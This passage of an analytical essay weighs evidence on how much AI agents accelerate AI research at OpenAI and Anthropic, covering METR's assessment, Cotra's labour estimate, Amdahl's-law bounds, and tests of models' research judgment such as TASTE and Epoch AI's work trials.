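hours. For a three-hour task with one hour of briefing and checking, a success rate of 46% saves 23 minutes and a rate of 79% saves 82 minutes. At 25%, delegating costs the researcher 15 minutes. The one-hour figure is invented, and a failed attempt often leaves something useful behind. But cutting the checking time to 15 minutes would make even the 25% case worthwhile, which makes faster checking as valuable as a better agent.

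The table separates OpenAI's measures by what they count.

| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running time per human workday | 3.1 workdays in August, 5.7 in October | Activity |
| Median researcher's agent use per day, at list prices | More than $600 in August, $2,400 in October | Activity |
| Experiments per experimenter | Record in August | Activity |
| Unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 46% in October | Results of single tasks |
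| Successful four-to-eight-hour tasks with human intervention | More than half | Human work still needed |

OpenAI's November report lists lines of code and experiments under "outputs", together with an index of its models' capabilities. Only the index measures something a laboratory ultimately wants, since neither a line of code nor an experimental run is itself a finding. However, METR (2026) points out in a note on measuring AI's contribution to research that capability measures show gains only after those gains have reached a finished model. Counts of code and experiments are available earlier but are less informative.

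OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If that is an even trade, the remaining 60% could do with agents what the full team does without them, so each person would be about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, but 1.7 is well below what the growth in running time might suggest. In interviews, researchers still criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", or large amounts of low-quality output.

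By Anthropic's index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index weights tasks by the human time they take, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. Even if the work Claude led took people no time, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times from that share. Any larger speed-up has to come from help with the other 74%.

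### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If agents speed up a whole laboratory, its models should improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's models have done so. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work but no payment.

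METR mainly used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

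The interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would make recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The benchmarks also have little room left for higher scores.

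METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without AI would run at about 1.2 times the old rate. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.6, which is less than a doubling. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but it had no comparison laboratory working without AI, and it thinks other factors probably influenced the initial rise in late 2025.

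Most of METR's reasons for crediting AI are not public. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic says they protect information that could help its competitors.

Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a role with Anthropic and declined a job offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Readers therefore have to rely more on METR's judgment than on its published data. METR's judgment is some evidence, since it saw far more than any other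 outsider, but other outsiders cannot check the 80% figure.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, objects that Anthropic gave the public its conclusion without the evidence, and contrasts the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible because Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but the statement conveyed less doubt than the company had.

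Anthropic's safety policy uses the factor of two as an early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was surprised that anyone found METR's result surprising. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The scores of unreleased models count against this reading.

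### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026) works out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress would imply that people were working much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If the pace of progress doubles while compute grows as before, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, and Cotra allows for two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace is proportional to the square root of labour, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for that, Cotra estimates that roughly ten times as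 much labour is needed, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

Each step is reasonable, but the errors multiply. If we only square the factor of 1.6 that METR's guess attributes to AI, we get 2.6, which is close to Kwa's estimate. The agreement with the staff's own reports is weak support, given how badly people have judged their own speed before.

By Amdahl's law, even if agents did their part instantly, they would have to help with at least 62% of researchers' work to speed it up 2.6 times, and almost all of that could be coding and running experiments. A tenfold speed-up would require them to help with at least 90%, so they would also have to save people time on work that requires judgment, such as choosing questions and interpreting results.

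METR's own findings don't settle which is right. It reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". An agent could still save a researcher a lot of time on a decision without making it. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

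### Testing judgment directly

A few tests measure judgment separately from the other factors that affect the company-wide figures. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, in 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for a human.

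With 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around 60% runs from roughly 50% to 70%, so the best model may have been little better than chance. Choosing the best of several models also exaggerates its score, just as it does for the current best result in a loop. A rerun in November is consistent with this. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reports that two newer models scored near chance and one below it. The score slightly below chance is most likely noise, but models that had improved greatly at coding showed no sign of having improved at picking the better proposal.

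The human figure is also well below 100%, because experts disagree about which proposals are good. An agent may not need taste at all when a short pilot run can decide between two ideas, as it usually could in *AI Research Preference Models*. But many safety proposals can't be tested in a five-minute pilot, and neither can the choice of which problem to study.

Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

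The agents also preferred their own output to better human work. An agent with this bias is a poor reviewer of its own results or those of another copy of itself, yet many systems in which agents approve each other's work depend on such reviews.

Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of Epoch AI's standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when their work was graded by hand, although the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's estimate for Anthropic relies on a version of the same index. If models with similar scores can differ by 17 points in real work, scores rising twice as fast need not mean that useful ability is improving twice as fast. Useful ability could also be improving faster than the index suggests, since Anthropic's model did better than its rival. Epoch AI's tasks come from one organisation and are graded against its own standard, so the gap might differ elsewhere.

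In OpenAI's November interviews, researchers credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in coming up with ideas would last. These accounts are recollections about a sample of ideas, and "helped generate" could mean anything from making a decisive suggestion to usefully summarizing old results.
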